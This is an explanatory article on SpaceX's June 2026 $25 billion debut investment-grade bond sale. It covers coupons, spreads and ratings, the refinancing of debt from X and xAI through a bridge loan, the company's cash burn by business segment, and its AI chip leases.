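# SpaceX's June 2026 bond sale: why a loss-making company borrowed $25 billion and how lenders judged it

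## The June 2026 borrowing plan and the basics of corporate bonds

On 23 June 2026, Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SpaceX), the American rocket and satellite company, sold $25 billion of bonds to large investors. A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. The borrower promises to pay interest at a fixed rate and repay the loan on a fixed date. These were SpaceX's first dollar bonds with an investment-grade rating, which rating agencies give to borrowers they consider fairly safe. Twelve days earlier, the company had priced the largest stock-market debut in history. It had lost $4.9 billion the previous year, mostly in artificial intelligence, and lenders disagreed about how much interest it should pay.

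SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its share sale, gives separate accounts for the company's three businesses, Space, Connectivity and AI. Space launches rockets for NASA, the US military and commercial customers, and is developing the much larger Starship. Connectivity is mostly Starlink, which sells internet access through some 9,600 satellites and had 10.3 million subscribers at the end of March 2026. Connectivity brought in $11.4 billion of the company's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025 and was the only one of the three to make an operating profit, $4.4 billion. The AI business consists of xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, the social network X (formerly Twitter), and very large data centres. Since May 2026, SpaceX has rented part of the data centres' capacity to Anthropic, a rival AI developer. The AI business had revenue of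 $3.2 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $6.4 billion.

The AI business was also new to SpaceX. The company bought xAI in February 2026, and xAI had taken over X only in March 2025. Elon Musk, who ran all three companies, wanted to put data centres in space, where he believes AI can avoid the cost of electricity on Earth (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX told investors that it expected to start launching data-centre satellites as early as 2028. Because Musk already controlled all three companies, SpaceX recast its past accounts as if they had always been combined. The $4.9 billion loss for 2025 therefore includes businesses that SpaceX did not own that year. Without the AI business, the same accounts show an operating profit of about $3.8 billion. Musk kept about 82% of the shareholder votes after the share sale.

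### From the share sale to the bond sale

On Thursday 11 June, SpaceX announced that it would sell 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, for a total of $75 billion (*Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). That was more than double the $29.4 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in 2019, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026). Trading began on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June. The banks running the sale also had an option to buy 83,333,333 more shares at the same price, and by 15 June they had used all of it.

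That is why some accounts give $75 billion and others about $86 billion for the same sale. The full 638.9 million shares at $135 come to $86.25 billion. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives a lower figure of about $85.7 billion for "gross proceeds". The prospectus gives the same $85.7 billion as the amount left after the banks' fees and other costs, which is almost certainly correct.

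Until 22 June, public information about a bond sale came from anonymous sources. On 18 June two of them told Reuters that bankers might start meeting investors the following week about a sale of at least $20 billion, though the size could still change (South China Morning Post, *SpaceX bankers prepare for potential US$20 billion bond offering, sources say*, 2026). One source expected five banks to run it: Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. The same five led the list of banks on the share sale. They had also provided the $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term bank loan meant to be replaced by longer-term funding, that the bonds would pay off. This is ordinary practice, but it gave the banks an interest in the sale beyond their fees, because the bond investors' money would repay their loan.

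SpaceX made its first public statement about the sale on Monday 22 June, in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Inaugural Bond Issuance* (2026). It said it was offering "senior unsecured notes" but did not give the size, price, maturities or banks. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Readies Its $20 Billion Bond Debut to Fund AI Ambition* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed person, that banks were calling investors that day and that the bonds would run for between five and 30 years. Dina's *SpaceX kicks off its debut investment-grade bond sale* (2026) listed the same five banks as arranging the calls and noted that SpaceX's shares had fallen about 8%.

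On 23 June SpaceX (2026) announced a $25 billion bond sale in five tranches (parts of a sale, each with its own maturity and interest rate), due between 2031 and 2056, at rates from 5.35% to 6.65%. Buyers were to pay on 26 June. The anonymous sources were right about the timing, the range of maturities and the minimum size. Davis Polk's *SpaceX $25 billion inaugural senior notes offering* ranks the sale as the largest investment-grade debut ever. Davis Polk, a law firm, advised the banks, so it is not a neutral source, but the size of a bond sale is easy to check.

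Most of the money was to refinance the bridge loan, as Dina and other reporters explained, though some headlines, including Bloomberg Law's, presented the sale as a way to fund AI. In its announcements on both days, SpaceX said it planned to repay the loan in full, cover the costs of the sale and keep the rest for "general corporate purposes", which could mean almost anything. If the loan stood at $20 billion, a little under $5 billion was left.

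The bonds are "senior unsecured", which means that SpaceX pledged no rockets, satellites or chips as security. If the company failed, bondholders would have an equal claim with its other ordinary lenders on whatever was left after secured lenders were paid, and would come ahead of shareholders. SpaceX did not have to register the bonds with the US securities regulator because it sold them under rules that limit buyers to large institutions and investors outside the United States. Small savers therefore could not buy the bonds directly, although they could buy SpaceX shares in June.

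### Coupon, yield, price and spread

Suppose a company borrows $100 for two years by selling a bond with a 6% coupon. The $100 it must repay at the end is the bond's face value, and the coupon is the fixed yearly interest as a percentage of that face value. The bondholder receives $6 after one year and $106 after two. Unless the company defaults, those payments stay the same whatever happens to the company or to interest rates.

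The price that someone will pay for them can change every day. The yield is the yearly return that a buyer earns by paying today's price and holding the bond to the end. With *y* for the yield, the two are tied together like this:

price = 6 / (1 + *y*) + 106 / (1 + *y*)²

At a yield of 6%, the price is exactly $100. Banks usually set a new bond's coupon so that the bond sells at or just below its face value, which makes the coupon a good first estimate of what the borrower is paying.

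Now suppose a two-year US Treasury bond, which is American government debt, yields 4.5%. Investors treat Treasury bonds as almost free of default risk. The invented company's bond yields 1.5 percentage points more, and this extra yield is its spread. Traders measure spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so this spread is 150 basis points. The spread compensates lenders mainly for the risk that the company will not repay, and partly for holding a bond that is harder to sell than a Treasury bond.

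Then the company reports a bad quarter, and investors decide that they want a spread of 250 basis points. Treasury yields have not moved, so the bond now has to yield 7%. The coupon is fixed, so the price has to fall, and the formula puts it at $98.19. As long as Treasury yields don't change, a wider spread and a lower price are two measures of the same change. But if Treasury yields rise, the price can fall even though nobody has changed their mind about the company. If the Treasury yield had gone from 4.5% to 5.5% and the spread had stayed at 150 basis points, the bond would also have fallen to $98.19. The spread is therefore a better guide than the price to what lenders think of SpaceX.

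The longer a bond has to run, the more its price moves when the spread changes. If the invented bond ran for 30 years instead of two, the same widening would cut its price from $100 to $87.59, because the holder would receive a coupon one percentage point too low for three decades. SpaceX's longest tranche runs for 30 years.

### Ratings and the order book

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. S&P and Fitch grade from AAA through AA, A and BBB to BB, B and below, with a plus or minus for finer steps. Moody's equivalent grades are Aaa, Aa, A, Baa, Ba and B, with the numbers 1 to 3 in place of the plus and minus. The lowest investment-grade rating is BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's), and anything below it is called high yield, or junk.

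This border matters more than the other steps because many insurers, pension funds and bond funds have rules that limit or forbid buying junk. A company that slips below it immediately loses some of its lenders. SpaceX started in the BBB tier, the lowest band of investment grade. Dina reported its ratings as Baa1 from Moody's, BBB+ from Fitch and BBB from S&P. Moody's or Fitch would have to cut its rating by three steps to reach junk, and S&P by two. Two companies with the same rating can still pay quite different spreads, because investors may think an agency has been too lenient or too harsh.

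Banks set the spread on a new bond through something like a short auction. They start with a spread somewhat wider than they expect the final one to be. Investors say how much they would buy, and the running total is called the order book. If it grows well beyond the amount on offer, the banks announce a narrower spread and see which investors drop out. They may do this more than once, and may also increase the size of the sale. When a further cut would lose too many of the buyers they want, they fix the terms and allocate the bonds. On $25 billion of debt, each quarter of a percentage point cut from the spread saves the borrower $62.5 million a year.

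Investors placed orders for about $89 billion of SpaceX's bonds, more than three and a half times what the company sold, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale*. The demand was real, but order totals like this overstate it. A fund that wants $100 million of a popular bond, and expects to get a third of what it asks for, has reason to ask for $300 million. Some investors also place orders at the opening spread and withdraw them at the final one.

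### Operating loss, net loss and negative free cash flow

People who argued over SpaceX's debt often cited different figures for the same year. All of the ones below come from the prospectus.

| SpaceX in 2025 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 18,674 |
| Costs of running the business | −21,263 |
| **Operating loss** | **−2,589** |
| Interest on debt | −1,945 |
| Interest earned on cash | 492 |
| Other items | −177 |
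| Tax | −718 |
| **Net loss** | **−4,937** |

The operating loss is the loss from running the business, before interest and taxes. The net loss includes both. Interest made up nearly $2 billion of the difference, so old debt accounted for a good part of the $4.9 billion net loss reported in headlines.

Neither figure measures cash. When SpaceX buys a computer chip, it pays at once, but its accountants spread the cost over the years in which they expect the chip to be useful. This yearly charge is depreciation. It lowers profit without any money leaving the company that year, and it is one reason why SpaceX's operations could bring in $6,785 million of cash in 2025 while the company reported a loss. The purchase itself counts as capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, data centres and rockets, and in 2025 this came to $20,737 million. Free cash flow is the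 first number minus the second:

6,785 − 20,737 = −13,952

SpaceX burned almost $14 billion in cash in a year when it lost $4.9 billion. A company can also burn cash in a profitable year. In 2024, SpaceX made a net profit of $791 million on the recast accounts but still burned $5.4 billion.

Arguments about debt also often use EBITDA, which stands for earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (amortisation is depreciation for intangible assets such as software or a brand). SpaceX publishes an "adjusted" version, which also leaves out pay in the form of shares and certain one-off charges. For 2025 it was a positive $6,584 million. A lender who thinks SpaceX could cut back its building programme if money ran short will find this figure useful. A lender who thinks the AI business cannot compete without ever more chips will look instead at the $14 billion cash burn, because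 a company that burns cash has to draw down its savings, sell more shares or borrow.

SpaceX told prospective bond buyers that it held $100.8 billion in cash and similar assets on 19 June 2026. Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026) pointed out that this was more than Microsoft had at the end of its last financial year. Most of the money had arrived only days earlier. SpaceX had held $15.9 billion at the end of March, and the share sale accounts for roughly all of the increase. At the company's 2025 rate of cash burn, $100.8 billion would last about seven years. But in the first three months of 2026, its operations brought in $1.0 billion and it spent $10.1 billion on long-lived assets. At that pace, the money would last less than three years.

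## The debt from X and xAI that the bonds replaced

SpaceX had almost no debt of its own before it bought xAI. The recast accounts in its prospectus show $22.0 billion of debt at the end of 2025, of which all but about $55 million came from X, xAI or leases on xAI's chips. In March 2026 SpaceX paid off $17.5 billion of this with the bridge loan, and in June it paid off the bridge loan with the bonds. The bonds were the third refinancing of about $6 billion that was first borrowed when Musk bought Twitter.

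### From Twitter to $17.5 billion of junk debt

Musk announced in April 2022 that he would buy Twitter for $44 billion. That October, banks led by Morgan Stanley lent part of the money to Twitter itself (soon renamed X), so the company had to repay it. The debt consisted of a $6.7 billion loan due in 2029 and two bridge loans of $3 billion each, for a total of $12.7 billion. A $500 million credit line probably explains why some press reports, including Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt*, give the total as $13 billion.

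The banks had planned to sell the debt to investors but could not do so for more than two years. The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk's debt costs* calls it one of Wall Street's most notorious cases of "hung" debt, the term for loans that banks can't sell as planned. Any bridge loan carries this risk, because the long-term financing meant to replace it may not become available. The rate on the riskier of X's two bridge loans could rise as high as 13%. In February and April 2025, X replaced both with a loan of just under $6 billion at a fixed rate of 9.5%.

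xAI bought X in March 2025, paying $33 billion in shares, and in June it borrowed another $5 billion. This took the form of $3 billion of bonds and $2 billion of loans, all due in 2030. Davis Polk's *xAI $2 billion term loan facility*, from the law firm that advised the lenders' side, gives the purpose of the loans as working capital and general corporate purposes. According to The Next Web, demand was modest even by the standards of the junk market.

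After some small repayments, five debts remained at the end of 2025. Two had floating rates, set at a fixed margin above SOFR (the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, a benchmark for overnight dollar loans).

| Debt at the end of 2025 | $ million | Interest rate | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| X loan of 2022 | 6,504 | SOFR + 6.50% | October 2029 |
| X loan of 2025 | 5,966 | 9.50% | October 2029 |
| xAI floating-rate loan | 995 | SOFR + 7.25% | June 2030 |
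| xAI fixed-rate loan | 995 | 12.50% | June 2030 |
| xAI bonds | 3,000 | 12.50% | June 2030 |
| **Total** | **17,460** | | |

Most of the known holders of the debt were specialist lenders. Octus' *SpaceX Lines Up $20B Goldman Sachs-Led Bridge Loan* lists funds run by Apollo, Fidelity, Oaktree and Sixth Street among them.

### The bridge loan of March 2026

When SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI on 2 February 2026, it immediately breached the terms of its $1.5 billion credit line, which it had not drawn on. The agreement did not allow subsidiaries to have as much debt as X and xAI had. In the prospectus, SpaceX calls this a "technical default", meaning it had breached a condition without missing a payment. The banks waived the breach on 2 March, the day SpaceX took out the bridge loan.

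That evening Bloomberg's *Musk's X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley was telling the old lenders to expect repayment in full, without disclosing where the money would come from. Seven weeks later, Wang and French (2026), in *Exclusive-SpaceX refinanced debt with stopgap $20 billion loan before IPO filing*, reported from a confidential draft of the prospectus that the money had come from a temporary $20 billion loan, which had helped to reduce SpaceX's total debt to $20.07 billion. That figure appears to leave out the chip leases. The published prospectus includes them and gives a total of $29.1 billion at the end of March.

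SpaceX paid $1.16 billion in penalties on top of the $17.5 billion of debt it repaid, because most of the old agreements penalised early repayment. The penalties were $425 million on X's loans, $221 million on xAI's loans and $518 million on xAI's bonds. The bond penalty was 17% of face value, which gave investors who had bought the bonds the previous June a high return. The prospectus mentions only a 6.25% penalty for repayment before July 2027, so the bonds probably also had a "make-whole" clause, which requires a borrower that repays early to pay most of the interest the lender would otherwise have earned.

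SpaceX recorded a loss of $1,526 million on the repayments, more than a third of its $4,276 million net loss for the first quarter of 2026. Part of the loss was penalties, and the rest was almost certainly upfront fees on the old loans that SpaceX had not yet charged against profit. Principal and penalties came to $18.6 billion. After SpaceX also paid accrued interest, roughly $1 billion of the bridge loan was left for other purposes.

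The new loan was unsecured, with a floating rate 0.75 to 1.75 percentage points above SOFR, depending on SpaceX's credit rating. On 31 March the effective rate was 4.58%. The loan was due on 2 September 2027, but SpaceX could extend it twice, by three months each time, for a fee of $50 million per extension. It could also repay the loan at any time without penalty.

In practice it had much less time than that. Wang and French reported that SpaceX might have to repay the loan with its share-sale money if it had not found other funds within six months of the sale, and the prospectus confirms this. Once SpaceX received the proceeds of a large enough share sale, it had six months to put "an amount equal to" those proceeds towards the loan. The share sale raised more than four times what SpaceX owed, so the clause covered the whole loan, though The Next Web had written only that it covered "at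 least some" of it. The sale closed on 15 June, which gave SpaceX until mid-December 2026 to repay.

The words "an amount equal to" let SpaceX find the money elsewhere. A second clause required it to put the proceeds of certain new borrowings towards the loan. A $25 billion bond sale would almost certainly count, so SpaceX had little choice about where the first $20 billion of the proceeds went.

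The bond sale closed on 26 June (SiliconANGLE, 2026). SpaceX had $100.8 billion in cash and similar assets on 19 June, before the sale closed, and about $100 billion at the end of the month. If it had kept the money from the bonds, the total would have been closer to $125 billion, so it must have repaid the bridge loan within days.

### What the bonds cost

SpaceX set these terms on 23 June. The last column is the face value multiplied by the coupon.

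| Due | Face value, $ million | Coupon | Interest per year, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 7,000 | 5.350% | 374.5 |
| 2033 | 6,000 | 5.650% | 339.0 |
| 2036 | 6,000 | 5.875% | 352.5 |
| 2046 | 2,500 | 6.600% | 165.0 |
| 2056 | 3,500 | 6.650% | 232.8 |
| **Total** | **25,000** | **5.855% on average** | **1,463.8** |

The bridge loan would have cost $916 million a year in interest at its March rate. Replacing it with bonds raised SpaceX's yearly interest by about $548 million. Of that increase, $255 million came from paying a higher rate on the same $20 billion, and $293 million came from borrowing $5 billion more.

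Any figure for the annual interest on the old X and xAI debt is only illustrative, because $7.5 billion of the debt had floating rates. If all of X's debt had carried the 9.5% rate of its fixed-rate loan, and all of xAI's had carried 12.5%, the interest would have been $1.81 billion a year.

| | Debt | Average rate | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and xAI debt (illustrative) | $17.5 billion | 10.4% | $1.81 billion |
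| Bridge loan | $20 billion | 4.58% | $0.92 billion |
| Bonds | $25 billion | 5.86% | $1.46 billion |

Outlook Business, citing Bloomberg, also puts the cost of the old debt at $1.8 billion. The true cost may have been a little higher, because applying SpaceX's own effective rates to all five debts gives about $2.0 billion. Those rates, which include 12.4% for X's floating-rate loan, spread each loan's upfront fees over its life.

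Press reports tended to compare $1.8 billion of annual interest before with $1.5 billion after. This understates the improvement, because SpaceX ended up owing $7.5 billion more than X and xAI had. A fairer comparison counts only the $18.6 billion SpaceX needed to clear the old debt, including penalties. At the bonds' average rate, that amount costs $1.09 billion a year, about $0.7 billion less than the illustrative $1.8 billion. The saving would cover the penalties in under two years, and the old debt had more than three years left to run.

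### Why SpaceX gave up a cheaper loan

The bridge loan, which SpaceX replaced after less than four months, looks cheaper than the bonds because it was a short, floating-rate loan from banks that expected to be repaid soon. Nobody was offering SpaceX 4.58% for ten or thirty years. The banks may also have lent cheaply in March partly to win leading roles in the share sale and the bond sale.

The bridge loan's floating rate also exposed SpaceX to rising US interest rates. SpaceX estimated that a rise of one percentage point would add about $200 million a year to the loan's cost. A rise of about 1.3 points would have made the loan as expensive as the bonds. A downgrade could also have raised the loan's margin, whereas the bonds' coupons are fixed.

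The bonds also gave SpaceX more time to repay. At the end of March, it had $21.5 billion of debt falling due in 2027, nearly all of it the bridge loan. None of the bonds falls due before 2031, and their average term, weighted by size, is almost 12 years. A company that plans to burn cash for several years has good reason to pay for the extra time. If it has to refinance $20 billion in a bad year, it may have to accept whatever terms it can get.

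SpaceX could instead have repaid the loan with the money from its share sale, since it had five times what it needed. Keeping the cash and borrowing costs money because cash earns less than the bonds pay. The margin on the bridge loan was at least 0.75 percentage points, so SOFR can have been no higher than about 3.8% in March. Money-market funds, where SpaceX keeps much of its cash, earn roughly that. Keeping $20 billion in cash while paying 5.86% on the same amount of debt would therefore cost about $400 million a year.

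SpaceX seems to have decided before the share sale not to use the proceeds to repay the bridge loan. It told prospective shareholders that their money would go towards AI computing, rockets and satellites, and did not mention the loan. The prospectus table showing how its finances would look after the sale still includes the $20 billion loan. The $400 million a year is best seen as what SpaceX pays to keep that $20 billion available to spend.

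### Why the same debt was cheaper on SpaceX's credit

Part of the fall from 10.4% to 5.9% could come from better market conditions, since the old debt dated from 2022 and 2025. At the end of 2025, SpaceX estimated the market value of xAI's 12.5% bonds at $3,173 million, about 6% above face value. A buyer at that price who held the bonds until 2030 would have earned a yield of just under 11%, so lenders had become somewhat more comfortable with xAI than they had been in June 2025. Six months later, SpaceX sold five-year bonds, which have a similar life, at 5.35%. General interest rates did not halve in those six months, so most of the difference must come from who owed the money.

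X and xAI owed the old debt themselves, and companies in their own groups guaranteed it. Lenders to X had a claim on nearly all of its assets, which had a book value of $42 billion, but still wanted interest of 9.5% or more. If X failed, those assets would be worth only what a buyer would pay for them. Lenders would much rather be repaid from earnings, but the AI business, which includes X, had none. Its adjusted EBITDA in 2025 was minus $1.2 billion, before any interest was paid. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) noted that much of xAI's revenue came from Musk's other companies.

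On the same measure, Connectivity earned $7.2 billion. Once SpaceX itself was the borrower, lenders could rely on payments from Starlink's customers to cover their interest. To protect that income, the bridge lenders' agreement barred SpaceX from moving Starlink's assets out of the group. It also capped the company's debt, minus most of its cash, at 3.75 times its yearly EBITDA.

As the new borrower, SpaceX also had access to a larger market, because it had the investment-grade ratings that X and xAI lacked. Outlook Business puts the market for investment-grade bonds at $8 trillion, compared with $3 trillion for junk bonds and the similar loans that X and xAI had relied on.

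The refinancing did not make the AI business any safer. SpaceX does not appear among the guarantors of the old debt, so if X and xAI had failed in February 2026, it could in principle have let their lenders take the losses and protected Starlink. Once it took out the bridge loan, SpaceX owed the money itself and would still owe it if the AI business collapsed.

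## How far the borrowing paid for AI

On 22 June SpaceX said the main purpose of the bonds was to repay the bridge loan, which took $20 billion of the $25 billion. The sale can therefore be read as a refinancing that funded no new project. It can also be read as indirect funding for AI, because SpaceX could have repaid the loan with money from the share sale. Selling bonds instead let it keep that money for chips and data centres.

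The origin of the old debt supports the first reading. About half of the bond money can be traced to Musk's purchase of Twitter, before xAI existed, and only a fifth to xAI's own borrowing. But that spending was over by June 2026. The second reading is about what SpaceX could do next, and the accounts of its three businesses are a better guide to that.

### Where the money went in 2025 and early 2026

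The figures below come from the prospectus SpaceX filed on 3 June, which contained the latest accounts for each business that bond buyers could have seen. The last line of each block is a rough proxy for the cash that business produced or used.

| $ million | Space | Connectivity | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2025** | | | | |
| Revenue | 4,086 | 11,387 | 3,201 | 18,674 |
| Operating profit or loss | −657 | 4,423 | −6,355 | −2,589 |
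| Adjusted EBITDA | 653 | 7,168 | −1,237 | 6,584 |
| Capital expenditure | 3,832 | 4,178 | 12,727 | 20,737 |
| Adjusted EBITDA minus capital expenditure | −3,179 | 2,990 | −13,964 | −14,153 |
| **January to March 2026** | | | | |
| Revenue | 619 | 3,257 | 818 | 4,694 |
| Operating profit or loss | −662 | 1,188 | −2,469 | −1,943 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | −351 | 2,087 | −609 | 1,127 |
| Capital expenditure | 1,052 | 1,332 | 7,723 | 10,107 |
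| Adjusted EBITDA minus capital expenditure | −1,403 | 755 | −8,332 | −8,980 |

The AI business accounted for 61% of SpaceX's capital expenditure in 2025 and 76% in the first quarter of 2026. Its capital expenditure that quarter was $7.7 billion, up from $2.6 billion a year earlier. Most of the money went on computers. During 2025, the original cost of the servers and networking equipment on SpaceX's books rose from $6.9 billion to $22.7 billion, while that of its data-centre infrastructure rose from $0.2 billion to $3.0 billion.

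In the first quarter, the AI business's revenue rose by $91 million from a year earlier, while its costs rose by $1.6 billion. Depreciation on chips accounted for more than half of the increase in costs. Much of the revenue had little to do with selling AI, since advertising on X supplied $1.8 billion of the business's $3.2 billion in 2025.

SpaceX reports its net loss, $4.9 billion in 2025, only for the whole company because it does not divide interest and tax among its three businesses. But nearly all of its debt came from X and xAI, so most of the $1.9 billion of interest belongs with AI. Adding the full $1.9 billion to the AI business's operating loss gives a loss of about $8.3 billion.

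The last rows of the table matter most for the bonds. In 2025 Starlink earned about $3.0 billion more than it invested, while the rocket business spent about $3.2 billion more than it earned, mainly because of Starship, so together they nearly paid for themselves. AI spent $14.0 billion more than it earned, about the same as the whole company's cash burn of $13.95 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, AI's shortfall was $8.3 billion and the company burned $9.1 billion. The measure is crude because it leaves out interest, tax and customers' advance payments, but these happened to roughly cancel out in both periods.

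The best evidence for calling the bonds AI finance is that only SpaceX's AI business had a large cash shortfall, however the company labelled the money. Some of the spending on rockets also serves AI, because SpaceX wants Starship to carry its data-centre satellites. The company spent $3.0 billion on Starship research and development in 2025 and counted all of it under Space.

### What the bonds added to SpaceX's cash

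SpaceX reported $100.8 billion of cash and similar assets on 19 June, a week before it received the bond money. It could repay the bridge loan with its own cash or sell the bonds and use the proceeds. The table excludes fees and interest.

| $ billion | Cash | Bridge loan | Bonds | Cash minus these debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position on 19 June | 100.8 | 20.0 | 0 | 80.8 |
| Repay the loan from cash | 80.8 | 0 | 0 | 80.8 |
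| Sell bonds and repay the loan | 105.8 | 0 | 25.0 | 80.8 |

The sale left SpaceX with $25 billion more to spend than repaying debt from cash would have. At the first quarter's pace, that would cover about seven and a half months of capital expenditure for the whole company, or a little over nine months for AI alone.

Compared with SpaceX's position on 19 June, however, the sale added only $5 billion. Both figures are right, and much of the disagreement over what the bonds paid for comes from which one people use. Those who see a refinancing compare the company just before the sale with the company just after it, while those who see AI finance compare it with a SpaceX that had paid off its loan and borrowed nothing. The second comparison is more useful here, because the share sale had given SpaceX only until mid-December to repay the bridge loan. Without new borrowing, it could not have kept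 the $20 billion it had in its account in June.

The last column of the table is the same in every row because the bonds added as much debt as cash, leaving SpaceX no richer. Once SpaceX has spent the money on chips, it also loses the interest the cash was earning and must cover the bonds' full cost from its businesses.

SpaceX's actual balance at the end of June was almost $6 billion lower than the figure in the table. The company kept spending during those days, and the two totals may not cover exactly the same assets.

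Besides the $15.9 billion of cash it reported for the end of March, SpaceX owned $7.8 billion of short-term securities, and in May it raised the limit on its unused credit line from $1.5 billion to $5 billion. These resources don't change the $25 billion difference, but they make it harder to argue that SpaceX needed the bonds to keep building in 2026.

If SpaceX had repaid the loan from cash instead of selling bonds, and kept burning $9.1 billion a quarter, its remaining $80.8 billion would have lasted a little over two years. With the bonds, it had enough for almost three. The sale let the company build for longer before raising money again, or build faster in the meantime, but it probably did not determine whether SpaceX built any particular data centre in 2026.

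### Why the figures do not settle SpaceX's motive

The comparison shows what the bonds made possible, but not why SpaceX sold them, because money from the bonds and the share sale is interchangeable once it is in the same account. SpaceX would have ended up with the same extra cash whether it wanted to buy chips or only to replace a short loan with longer debt.

There are good reasons to believe the stated purpose. As Axios noted, companies often refinance a bridge loan in the bond market after they go public. Before the share sale, SpaceX had also told investors that it might replace the loan with the proceeds of "notes offerings, bank borrowings, or other financial arrangements". If it had been raising money specifically for AI, it might have been expected to borrow far more than $5 billion above what it owed.

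The same prospectus also supports the reading that the borrowing helped pay for AI. SpaceX said it would use "a range of debt and equity financing solutions" to pay for future growth and keep plenty of cash, and it listed AI computing first among its uses for the money from the share sale. Borrowing to preserve that money fits the plan well. Axios itself treated the size of the bond sale as a reminder of how large the AI building boom had become.

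*SpaceX turns to bond market to raise capital, reports $100.8 billion cash*, an article in the Bangladeshi business newspaper Bonik Barta, quotes a third explanation. In this view, SpaceX chose debt over more shares to avoid "further shareholder dilution", which would leave existing owners with a smaller part of the company. The dilution would have been small. At the June price of $135, raising another $25 billion would have taken about 185 million new shares, or 1.4% of the total after the share sale, and would barely have reduced Musk's control. A better reason to avoid a second share sale so soon after the first is that it might have pushed the price down.

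Avoiding dilution explains only why SpaceX preferred bonds to shares. The company could have repaid the loan from cash, so this explanation works only if it already wanted to keep that cash, either to spend or as a reserve. Given where its money was going, AI was the most likely use, but SpaceX could also have wanted a large reserve to protect its credit rating.

### The chip leases outside the bonds

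Some of SpaceX's borrowing was tied to AI much more directly. Investment vehicles run by Valor Equity Partners, a private equity firm, buy AI chips partly with loans led by Apollo, which had held some of the old X and xAI debt. The vehicles then lease the chips to an xAI subsidiary, which pays for them over several years. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board, so SpaceX must disclose the leases as dealings with a related party.

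SpaceX lists three leases with total payments of $6,986 million, $6,633 million and $6,587 million, or $20.2 billion over their full terms, including interest. By the end of April 2026 its subsidiaries had paid $2.8 billion, leaving $17.4 billion to pay. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. Where SpaceX is the guarantor, it has to pay if the xAI subsidiary cannot, and the vehicle's claim on SpaceX would normally rank equally with the bondholders' claims. The vehicle also owns the chips, which the bondholders cannot claim.

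The accounts classify the leases as "failed sale-leaseback transactions". In an ordinary sale and leaseback, a company sells an asset, removes it from its books and rents it back. Accounting rules forbid this treatment if the lease leaves the seller with most of the benefits of ownership. The sale is still legally a sale, and the buyer still pays, but the accounts treat the arrangement as a loan. SpaceX therefore keeps the chips among its assets, depreciates them and records what it owes the vehicle as debt.

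At the end of 2025, SpaceX recorded $4.5 billion of debt from the first transaction, made that November. After a second transaction in January 2026, the total was $9.0 billion at the end of March. These are very probably the first two Valor leases, because SpaceX's note on the debt refers to its note on related parties. The third lease does not seem to be in the March figures. If it is similar in size and SpaceX accounts for it the same way, debt from the chip leases would reach $13 billion or $14 billion.

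This debt paid for AI hardware, while most of the bond money repaid the bridge loan. The $9.0 billion was already almost twice the $5 billion left from the bond sale after that repayment. The January transaction alone brought in at least $4.5 billion, equal to nearly three-fifths of what the AI business spent on long-lived assets that quarter. The leases do not reduce the capital expenditure figures above, because SpaceX almost certainly includes the full cost of the chips in those figures and counts the money from the vehicles as borrowing.

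The payments also give a rough idea of the interest rate. The first lease requires $6,986 million in all, and SpaceX's subsidiaries had paid $885 million by the end of 2025. If all of that went towards the first lease, they still had to pay $6,101 million to clear a debt of $4,507 million. The difference of $1,594 million is interest. SpaceX's repayment schedule spreads the debt over five years, so that the average dollar stays outstanding for about 2.9 years:

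1,594 / (4,507 × 2.9) ≈ 12%

This estimate uses a few published totals, and a different payment schedule would change it somewhat. It measures the cost to SpaceX, which differs from the rate on the Apollo-led loans because the rent must also provide a return for the vehicle's own investors. SpaceX reports an average rate of 4.4% for "other financings" in the same part of its accounts. That figure seems to describe a small group of equipment loans, since a rate that low would not produce payments as large as those on the leases.

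A rate of about 12% is close to what xAI paid on its old bonds and roughly double the 5.86% average on SpaceX's new ones. The rate is probably this high because the subsidiary agreed to the first two transactions before SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so the vehicles had to rely on xAI's credit. The June bonds replaced xAI's expensive loans and bonds but left these leases in place.

SpaceX also owed $1.2 billion on leases at the end of 2025, at an even higher average rate of 22.6%. This debt dates from 2024 and is probably also for xAI's equipment, because SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses could have borrowed at far lower rates.

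The yearly payments matter as much to bond buyers as the rates. If the third Valor lease also lasts about five years, the three leases together will cost SpaceX well over $3 billion a year. Yearly interest on the bonds is less than half that, although the lease payments also gradually pay off the lease debt.

### What SpaceX planned to build on the ground

SpaceX gave no dollar budget for AI when it explained how it would fund its growth. It said that capital expenditure would "scale as quickly as we are able to deploy power and compute", in pursuit of a market it estimated at $26.5 trillion. It also expected the AI business to take several years to reach steady positive adjusted EBITDA, and lenders had to estimate for themselves how much money it might need before then.

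SpaceX had specific plans for expanding its data centres on the ground. It had two large ones, Colossus and Colossus II, whose chips could together draw about 1.0 gigawatt of power. The next stage of Colossus II was to add at least 220,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors and more than 400 megawatts. SpaceX expected to run the site mainly on its own natural-gas power plant, and in early 2026 it agreed to buy another $925 million of turbines by 2029.

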